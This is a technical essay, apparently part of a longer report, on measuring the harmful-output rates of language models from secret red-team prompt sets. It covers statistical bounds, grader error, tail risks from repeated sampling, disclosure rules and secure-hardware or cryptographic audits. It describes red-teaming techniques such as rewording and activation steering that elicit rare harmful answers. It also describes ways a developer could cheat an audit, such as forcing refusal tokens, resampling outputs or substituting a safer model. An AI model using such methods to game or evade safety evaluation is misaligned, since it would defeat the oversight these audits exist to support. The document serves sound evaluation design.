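The campaigns test something more demanding, even though that result looks weak beside a bound of 1.0%. In Kaur's example, a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. To get the same reduction from a fixed benchmark, a model would have to pass about 4,400 prompts without a failure, assuming failure rates of 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. If the campaign would instead break 85% of acceptable models, its failure would cut the odds by only a third.

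These percentages are illustrative. To measure the first, the auditor needs a reference model known to have the dangerous capability, and Kaur notes that laboratories almost never report how often their procedures succeed on such a model. The second is harder to measure because it requires models already known to be acceptable.

### Prompts that come in families

Variations on one idea tend to succeed or fail together, so 300 prompts can carry the information of far fewer. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. Let g be the number of prompts per family and, in this formula only, let r be the correlation between two outcomes from the same family. The variance of the observed rate then grows by a factor of

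1 + (g − 1)·r.

With 15 families of 20 prompts and r = 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 103 independent ones. Kaur warns against using this number in the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each family has its own harmful-output rate, drawn from a Beta distribution. The table gives the resulting 95% bounds.

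| Correlation within families | Design effect | Equivalent independent prompts | Bound, no harmful outputs | Bound, 6 harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 103 | 1.8% | 5.4% |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | 45 | 3.4% | 7.9% |
| 0.74 | 15.1 | 20 | 9.3% | 14.1% |

The last row uses a correlation that Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured for school mathematics problems built from shared templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time when Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, but only 51% of the time when the 100 problems came from 10 templates. Coding tasks from the same software repository had a correlation of only about 0.03, so the loss of coverage depends heavily on what the items share.

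Red-team prompts probably lie between these cases. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) notes that testers often build adversarial prompts iteratively around a known vulnerability. The study grouped prompts from four attack sets by similarity of meaning, and found that counting every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. At those ratios, 300 prompts would be equivalent to between 54 and 231 independent ones. The study tested only two small, older models.

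Six harmful outputs are too few to estimate the correlation well, and publishing an estimate would use privacy budget. The auditor can instead take the correlation from public red-team results, which uses no privacy budget, and apply it to either an exact or a noisy count. Qiu found that this approach works for coding tasks, where results from ten earlier systems usually predicted the extra spread for a typical new system to within 3%.

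Family-based methods can also protect the conformal threshold. In the simplest method, from *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (2018), the auditor draws one prompt at random from each family and ranks only the scores of those prompts. With 15 families, the 90% threshold is the highest of the 15 scores. A 95% threshold would need at least 19 families.

Ranking one prompt per family leaves most of the data unused, so the same paper repeats the draw many times and combines the results. It proved coverage of only 80% for a nominal 90%, but *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) proved the full 90%. That paper also studies a method that uses every score and gives each family equal weight. The next prompt's family counts as a sixteenth family, so each of the 300 scores has a weight of 1/320, and the threshold is the 288th score instead of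 the 271st.

This guarantee applies to a prompt from a new family and assumes that the 15 families are exchangeable with the new one. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) extends the method to a family from which the user has already seen a few results.

The 288th score leaves few higher ranks to allow for the noise that privacy adds. If the guarantee protects single prompts, the noisy binary search with seven steps and ρ = 0.5 has to target rank 298, which is just possible. The exponential mechanism at ε = 1 would have to target a rank above 300. The auditor must also choose the family method before seeing the scores. Switching to it after noticing that the failures cluster lets the secret data influence the release outside the private mechanism.

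### What the grader misses

So far, a harmful output has meant one that the grader flagged. If the grader misses a share m of harmful outputs and flags a share f of harmless ones, the flagged rate p and the true rate θ satisfy

p = (1 − m)·θ + f·(1 − θ), so θ = (p − f)/(1 − m − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen (1978). For an upper bound, the auditor can set f to 0, because ignoring false alarms only makes the bound more conservative, and then divide the usual bound by 1 − m. With 6 flagged outputs, the bound rises from 3.9% to 4.3% if the miss rate is 10%, and to 5.6% if it is 30%.

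Those figures are for a known miss rate. Suppose the auditor instead estimates it by running the grader on 50 outputs that people have judged harmful. To keep 95% confidence overall, the auditor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the miss rate and 2.5% in the flagged rate.

| Share of harmful outputs missed | Bound if the miss rate is known | Bound if estimated from 50 harmful outputs | Known miss rate, noisy count of 6 at ε = 1 |
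|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |
| 30% | 5.6% | 7.8% | 5.9% |

Uncertainty about the grader therefore loosens the bound more here than the privacy noise does. The correction uses no privacy budget if the 50 outputs come from outside the secret set.

Finding suitable outputs is difficult. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) use a small set of human labels to estimate both of an automatic grader's error rates, then test a model on a much larger set labelled only by the grader. They show that having to estimate the error rates makes the test considerably less powerful. Their main illustration uses 100 human labels and a failure limit of 25%. If the true failure rate were 2%, 100 random outputs would include about two harmful ones, far too few for a useful estimate of the grader's miss rate.

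Harmful outputs from other models are easier to collect, but a grader may score them differently. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, found that changing only the style of the outputs raised a safety grader's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

An audit can also produce false alarms. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 outputs that an automatic grader had flagged during attacks. People judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other graders did little better than chance. Because the sample contains only flagged outputs, it was probably harder to judge than a typical one, and it can't be used to measure how often graders miss harm.

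The auditor can easily remove false alarms by reading the six flagged outputs, but the missed cases are among the other 294. An auditor with only 300 outputs should probably have people grade them all, since that takes less work than properly validating an automatic grader. If the auditor relies on a grader that catches one harmful output in five, even a test with no flagged outputs supports a bound of only 5.0%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that a flagged rate of zero can't bound the true rate without independent human labels.

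### Harms that appear only over many runs

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. The auditor runs each prompt only once, which is enough to bound the average rate of harmful answers over prompts and runs but can't show how those answers are spread among the prompts.

An observed success rate of 2% could mean that 2% of prompts always succeed and the rest never do, or that every prompt succeeds 2% of the time. An attacker who can try each prompt 100 times would succeed with 2% of prompts in the first case and 87% in the second.

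Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured this effect using 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and no jailbreaks. They took one output per request by always choosing the model's most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 more at random. An automatic grader scored the outputs.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single output | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
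|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These are small, older models, and some of the outputs flagged as harmful could be grader errors. With 10,000 outputs per request, even a grader with a low false-positive rate would often flag at least one harmless output. Still, the large differences between the models suggest that much of the effect is real.

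Sampling 10,000 outputs for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The average of these weights estimates how often the original model would produce harm. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer outputs, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000.

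In the same experiments, Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ways, generally keeping its meaning and without trying to get around the safeguards. One rewording raised Phi-4's probability of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes from about one in a million to 19%. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the probability is low for other wordings of the same request.

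They also tried to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher harm probability is 1 − Fⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewrites, and their forecasts were accurate on the remaining 70%. However, a random split of the rewrites would put versions of the same request in both parts, which would make the test easier than forecasting new kinds of request. Qiu found the same overlap in an early version of the mathematics experiment and split the data by original question instead.

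Like the search by Nazeri and colleagues, importance sampling requires access to the model's internals. It can also give too low an estimate if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harm that the original model can produce.

If an auditor runs each prompt 100 times and counts the prompts that produce at least one harmful output, replacing a prompt still changes the count by at most 1, so differential privacy requires no more noise than it would for a single run. The bound then applies to the share of prompts that succeed within 100 tries. But people should check the flagged outputs before the auditor counts the prompts, because false alarms accumulate over repeated runs. A grader that flags 1% of harmless outputs would flag at least one output for 63% of harmless prompts.

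### Attackers after release

A random sample from today's attacks doesn't represent next year's, but the auditor can calculate how much a given change could raise the bound. If 5% of future attack prompts use a technique missing from the source, and the other 95% still follow the source distribution, the bound rises from 3.9% to 8.7% in the worst case, where the new technique always works.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*, give a similar result for conformal thresholds. The auditor gives each calibration score a fixed weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, for instance a lower weight for older prompts. Coverage is then at least

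1 − α − (Σ wᵢ·dᵢ)/(1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the scores before and after the i-th score and the new one swap places. Total variation distance is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. If the scores are independent and the distributions of the i-th score and the new one are δ apart in total variation, dᵢ is at most 2δ − δ².

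Suppose 200 of the auditor's prompts are a year old and 100 are recent. The recent scores have the same distribution as the next score, and the old scores' distribution is at a distance of 0.2 from it. With equal weights, coverage could fall 23.9 percentage points short of 90%. Giving the old scores a weight of 0.1 reduces the possible shortfall to 6.0 points. Dropping them removes it but leaves only 100 scores.

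A new style of prompt doesn't weaken the guarantee if the model handles it as well as the old ones, because only changes in the scores matter. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to any bounded loss that never increases as the setting becomes stricter, so it also covers a filter tuned on the prompts.

These methods can work with private data. They already require the auditor to fix the weights without looking at the scores, and since no weight exceeds 1, one prompt changes a weighted count by at most 1. But the noise stays the same while the total weight falls. In the example with a weight of 0.1, scores with a total weight of only about 11 can lie above the threshold, compared with 29 for the unweighted set, so the same noise affects a private search much more.

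The secret prompts contain no information about attacks that nobody has invented yet, so the auditor has to assume how much future prompts will differ from them. An honest release would give the bound for the stated source and also the bounds if 1%, 5% or 10% of future prompts come from somewhere else. For the exact count of 6, the bounds for those three cases are 4.9%, 8.7% and 13.5%. The same calculation works on a private bound and uses no extra privacy budget.

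## How evaluators publish now and what else could protect the set

Readers would learn more from a bound published with its prompt source, sample size and privacy budget than from several recent disclosures based on secret test sets. But adding noise to a published figure can't hide the prompts from the company that runs the tested model, so an auditor who wants to do that needs other tools, such as secure hardware.

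### Recent disclosures

OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its cyber jailbreak evaluations, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not give the number of requests or a confidence interval alongside these figures. If the remaining 8.5% were 17 requests out of 200, the 95% upper bound on the share not refused would be 12.5%. If they were 170 out of 2,000, the bound would be 9.6%.

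Developers report other results only in words. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to difficult requests from real use and human red teaming. According to a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In the summary of its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, and fewer failed and borderline responses than Opus 4.8 in a new test on elections. Anthropic's older card for Claude 2 is more useful because it gives counts. Its 4 failures among 328 prompts support an upper bound of 2.8% on the failure rate, if the prompts were independent draws.

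MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. It publishes each system's grades, both overall and for each type of hazard. *Technical Users* explains that the official test uses the private prompts and a private automatic grader, and that developers may not publish practice results under the MLCommons name. The *Robust Assessment Standard* says that the grades compare a system's number of violations with those of several reference models. A reader therefore can't turn a grade into a bound on the system's violation rate without knowing the reference models' rates.

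Differential privacy would be practical for a test of this size, since noise at ε = 1 hardly changes a bound based on dozens of failures. But none of the results above comes with a privacy budget.

Government evaluators can routinely publish intervals with their scores. NIST's *AITE Test Results*, the results page for a set of scientific tests, has a column for scores with 95% intervals. Its example entry gives an error of 0.27 with an interval from 0.24 to 0.30. These tests cover tasks such as reading images of quantum devices, not red teaming.

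### Reporting rules in California and Europe

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 links to a redacted risk report from August 2026.

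SB 53 doesn't prescribe a statistic, so a private bound could probably serve as the summary of one test result, but it couldn't replace the unredacted record. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer who publishes a noisy count should disclose the noise. A bound on outputs that score above 0.5 for severity is only indirect evidence about catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

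The EU published its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to sending the EU's AI Office a report on each covered model, with evaluation results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so a private bound alone would not be enough. They also publish a summary of the report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out material that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information. A private bound would fit well in that summary.

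If the evaluator has kept the prompts secret from the developer, the developer has no samples to send to the AI Office, and the evaluator would have to send them directly. The privacy budget of the published bound doesn't cover that disclosure.

### The developer sees the prompts

The simplest way to test a proprietary model is to send prompts to the developer's servers. In the running example, the developer would then have all 300 prompts and their outputs. It could grade the outputs itself and find the six failures, however much noise the auditor later added to the count.

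Such leaks are common in ordinary research. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey in which 42% of the papers reviewed may have exposed test data to the developer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Together, these papers may have exposed about 4.7 million examples from 263 benchmarks. A contract can forbid the developer to log the prompts or train on them, but the auditor has few ways to check that the developer complied.

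If the model's weights are public, the auditor can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines. For closed models, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outside testing has required either the evaluator to hand over the prompts or the developer to hand over the weights.

### Testing inside secure hardware

A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip's manufacturer builds secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a signing key. When an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. It also signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software the enclave has loaded. An outsider can rebuild the same software from its source code and check that the fingerprints match before sending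 any data.

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, built a procedure for testing models on this basis:

1. The evaluator or the developer starts an enclave and pays for it. This party can shut the enclave down but has no other special power over it.
2. Both parties check the signed fingerprint.
3. The developer uploads the model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads the prompts and the evaluation code, all encrypted.
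4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, provided that a tool confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, which can't send data out.
5. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both of them, as agreed beforehand.

In 2026 they used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary model. The two evaluators were AVERI, an independent research institute, and Singapore's AI safety institute. AVERI used AILuminate prompts that no model had ever processed, and its staff graded the outputs themselves. The Singapore institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in the local context. The published account lists the hazards covered, such as cyberattacks and self-harm, but doesn't give the number of prompts, a score or an interval.

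This went considerably further than an earlier trial by the British AI safety institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. That trial used a public model, GPT-2, and five rows of a public biology dataset. According to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), the evaluation took less than two hours once the model and data were in place.

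An enclave's guarantee holds only if the cloud company and the chip manufacturer don't collude. In the Gemini pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the developer from whom the evaluators were hiding the prompts. Trask and colleagues also acknowledge that Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint, that outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the operating system's builds, and that some of the model's proprietary code was not inspected. AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. The pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test, but a sceptical evaluator would want a cloud company other than the developer and an independent service to check the fingerprint.

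On suitable hardware, the protection adds very little running time. Rajore and colleagues measured 0.0535 seconds per example for Llama 2 7B on a GPU in confidential mode and 0.0530 seconds without it, a difference of 1%. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck.

An enclave on an ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an Amazon enclave without a GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on an unprotected GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times the cost of a GPU matches the processor without an enclave. With the enclave, the ratio is 48. If the auditor's 300 prompts averaged 500 tokens each, including the answers, the test would take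 about 23 hours and cost $8.70 in the enclave, compared with 12 minutes and $0.18 on the GPU. The enclave is therefore affordable for a small model and a small prompt set.

Schnabl and colleagues also have the enclave sign a statement that ties fingerprints of the model, the test code and the prompts to the result, and publish it in a public log. The developer can later serve the model from another enclave that gives each user evidence that the answers come from the audited model. Without that step, a developer could submit one model for testing and sell access to another.

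A bound still applies only to the version tested. The compressed Llama model produced toxic outputs in 2.4% of cases and the uncompressed one in 2.6%, but similar rates on one benchmark don't show that they fail equally often on other prompts. The enclave can prove that a developer derived the compressed model from the original, but it can't prove that they behave alike.

Secure hardware also doesn't reduce what the published result reveals. If the enclave releases an exact count, a differencing attack still works. The auditor can combine secure hardware with differential privacy by having the approved code count the failures, draw the noise and release only the noisy count.

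### Cryptographic proofs that the model ran

A cryptographic proof of inference lets a reader check a computation without trusting a hardware manufacturer. The developer publishes a commitment, which fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It then provides a proof with each answer that the committed model generated that answer. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, November 2026) presented one such system, FlashProve.

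The proofs solve a different problem from enclaves. Whoever produces the proof has to run the model on the prompt, so the developer still sees the prompt. With the proof, the auditor can be sure that the developer didn't substitute a safer model during the test.

Proofs have recently become much faster to produce. *DiFR* (2025) cites about 2,646 seconds per token for an earlier system applied to a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved all 4,096 tokens of a sequence from the open model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. Proving the tokens still took 41 to 50 times as long as computing them. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as an ordinary system takes to process the same input.

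At Sable's speed, proofs for 300 sequences of that length would take 7.7 hours and cost about $19. They would fill 39 gibibytes, and an auditor could check them in about 1.6 hours on one processor core. The auditor couldn't pass them on to the public, because a reader would need each prompt and answer to check its proof. Sable's proofs also reveal some information about the computation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights.

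Sable and FlashProve prove the output of an integer version of the model, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The integer version's harmful-output rate could therefore differ from the original's, so a bound from such a test covers the model users get only if the developer serves them the integer version.

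Song's own system avoids this substitution by checking random samples of the computation the developer ran, within a tolerance for rounding. Song designed it to catch a provider who saves money by running a cheaper model. With the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens of every response and still pass. A few tokens can decide the outcome of a safety audit. For example, a developer could force the opening words of a refusal and let the model continue from there. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

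Random sampling gives the developer another way to cheat. If a prompt produces a harmful answer half the time, the developer could run it several times and submit a harmless answer with a valid proof. Sable prevents this by deriving the random choices from a number that the user supplies. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check sampling. By default, its proof covers a single token.

To convince the public, the auditor would need a proof that covers the whole calculation and hides the prompts. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) shows how to combine proofs of individual answers into evidence for an overall score, for models up to medium-sized transformers. A red-team audit would also have to prove that the grader ran correctly on every output. This is possible for an automatic grader, though it requires proving a second model's computation, but no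 such proof can cover a human grader's judgment.

### Joint computation

Secure multi-party computation lets the auditor and the developer run the test together without the auditor revealing its prompts or the developer revealing its weights. Each party splits its data into random-looking shares that reveal nothing individually. The two then carry out the model's operations on the shares, exchanging masked messages, and combine their shares only at the end to reveal the agreed result.

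This protection doesn't depend on a chip manufacturer, but it is slow. Rajore and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B on 5,153 examples from the LAMBADA dataset, where the task is only to predict the last word of a passage. Each example took 12.3 seconds, about 230 times as long as ordinary computation, and required about 39 gigabytes of communication. If every token of a 300-token answer took as long, one answer would take about an hour and the auditor's 300 answers nearly 13 days. Reusing intermediate results would shorten this time, but a larger model would take longer.

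The system they tested also assumes that both parties know the model's architecture and follow the protocol. Stricter protocols can detect departures from the agreed steps, but they can't detect whether the developer entered the weights it sells or a safer set, so the developer would still have to commit to its weights beforehand. For most audits, a GPU enclave is a better choice unless the parties distrust every available chip manufacturer.

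### Simpler choices

Much of this technology is unnecessary if a third party that both sides trust, such as a government institute, receives the prompts and the model and runs the test itself. The bound would be the same, but the third party could leak the prompts or the model, and readers would have to trust the result it reports.

Retiring prompts after a single use stops a developer from preparing for the exact prompts in the next test. The auditor has to write 300 new prompts for each test, but every model then gets a bound based on prompts its developer hasn't seen. The developer can still read the old prompts, so retirement doesn't keep dangerous content from it or stop it from preparing for a technique that the next set reuses.

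Coarse rounding hides small changes in the count. Suppose the auditor decides in advance to round every bound up to the next of 1%, 2%, 5% or 10%. Six failures in 300 then give a published bound of 5%, as does any count from 2 to 8. The bound keeps its 95% confidence because rounding only raises it. Rounding isn't differentially private, because a ninth failure would always change the published bound from 5% to 10%.

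A pass-or-fail verdict reveals even less. If the limit is 5%, the auditor announces a pass for 8 or fewer failures. A model with a true harmful-output rate of 2% would pass 85% of the time. With a limit of 4%, the auditor could allow only 6 failures, and the same model would pass 61% of the time.

Such a verdict can be made differentially private with very little loss. With noise at ε = 1, a noisy count of 8 still supports a bound below 5%, so the auditor can keep the same cut-off. The chance that the 2% model passes falls only from 85% to 82%. When a regulator needs to know only whether a model meets a fixed limit, this is probably the best private release available to an auditor with 300 prompts.

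The table compares the options for a count of 6. An auditor can combine several of them.

| Method | Whom it keeps the prompts from | What outsiders can check | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy count, ε = 1 | Readers of the result | The arithmetic after the noise | 4.1% for a noisy count of 6 |
| Rounding up | Readers, with no formal guarantee | Nothing | 5% |
| Pass or fail at 5% | Readers, with no formal guarantee unless noisy | Nothing | 5% after a pass |
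| Trusted third party | The developer | Nothing | 3.9% |
| Retiring prompts | Nobody, but limits later misuse | The whole test, if the auditor publishes the old prompts | 3.9% |
| Secure hardware | The developer and the cloud company | Which software, model and prompts produced the result | 3.9% |
| Cryptographic proof | Nobody by itself | Which model produced the outputs, given the prompts | 3.9%, for the version proved |
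| Joint computation | The developer | Nothing by default | 3.9% |

### Checking a bound from secret data

A reader can recompute the 4.1% bound from the noisy count of 6, the number of prompts and ε, but can't tell whether the auditor tested 300 prompts, graded them fairly or drew the noise only once. If a dishonest auditor secretly redrew the noise and published the lowest count, readers couldn't detect it from the published figure.

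The auditor can rule out some of this by publishing a hash of the prompt set before the test, along with the grader, the cut-off and the formula for the bound. If the auditor later swapped out the prompts that failed, the hash of the new set wouldn't match. The auditor should include a long random number in the hashed data, because otherwise someone who knew 299 of the 300 prompts could test guesses at the last one. A hash doesn't show that the prompts are any good, since a set of harmless requests would also produce a valid one.

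The noise needs a similar safeguard. After grading, the auditor can commit to the count and to a secret random number. A regulator then supplies a second random number, and a fixed formula turns the two into the noise. This prevents the auditor from steering the result without letting the regulator work out the exact count. But the public can't verify the calculation directly, because revealing the auditor's number would reveal the noise and therefore the count. A confidential inspector has to check it, or the auditor has to supply a cryptographic proof that hides the number.

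An enclave can do the same by drawing the noise itself and signing the result. The auditor could still run it repeatedly and publish only the best result, so the enclave has to record every run in a public log, including abandoned ones.

An inspector with access to the secret set should regrade all 300 outputs, which would probably take a few days. If the inspector regrades only 30 at random and finds no mistakes, as many as 27 of the 300 grades could still be wrong at 95% confidence, more than four times the number of failures the auditor reported.

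The strongest outside check is to publish the prompts once the auditor has retired them and the developer has fixed the weaknesses they exposed. Readers could then compare the prompts with the earlier hash, judge their quality and rerun them if the tested model is still available. Prompts that contain hazardous detail can never be published, so a second evaluator with the necessary clearance would have to repeat the test in private.
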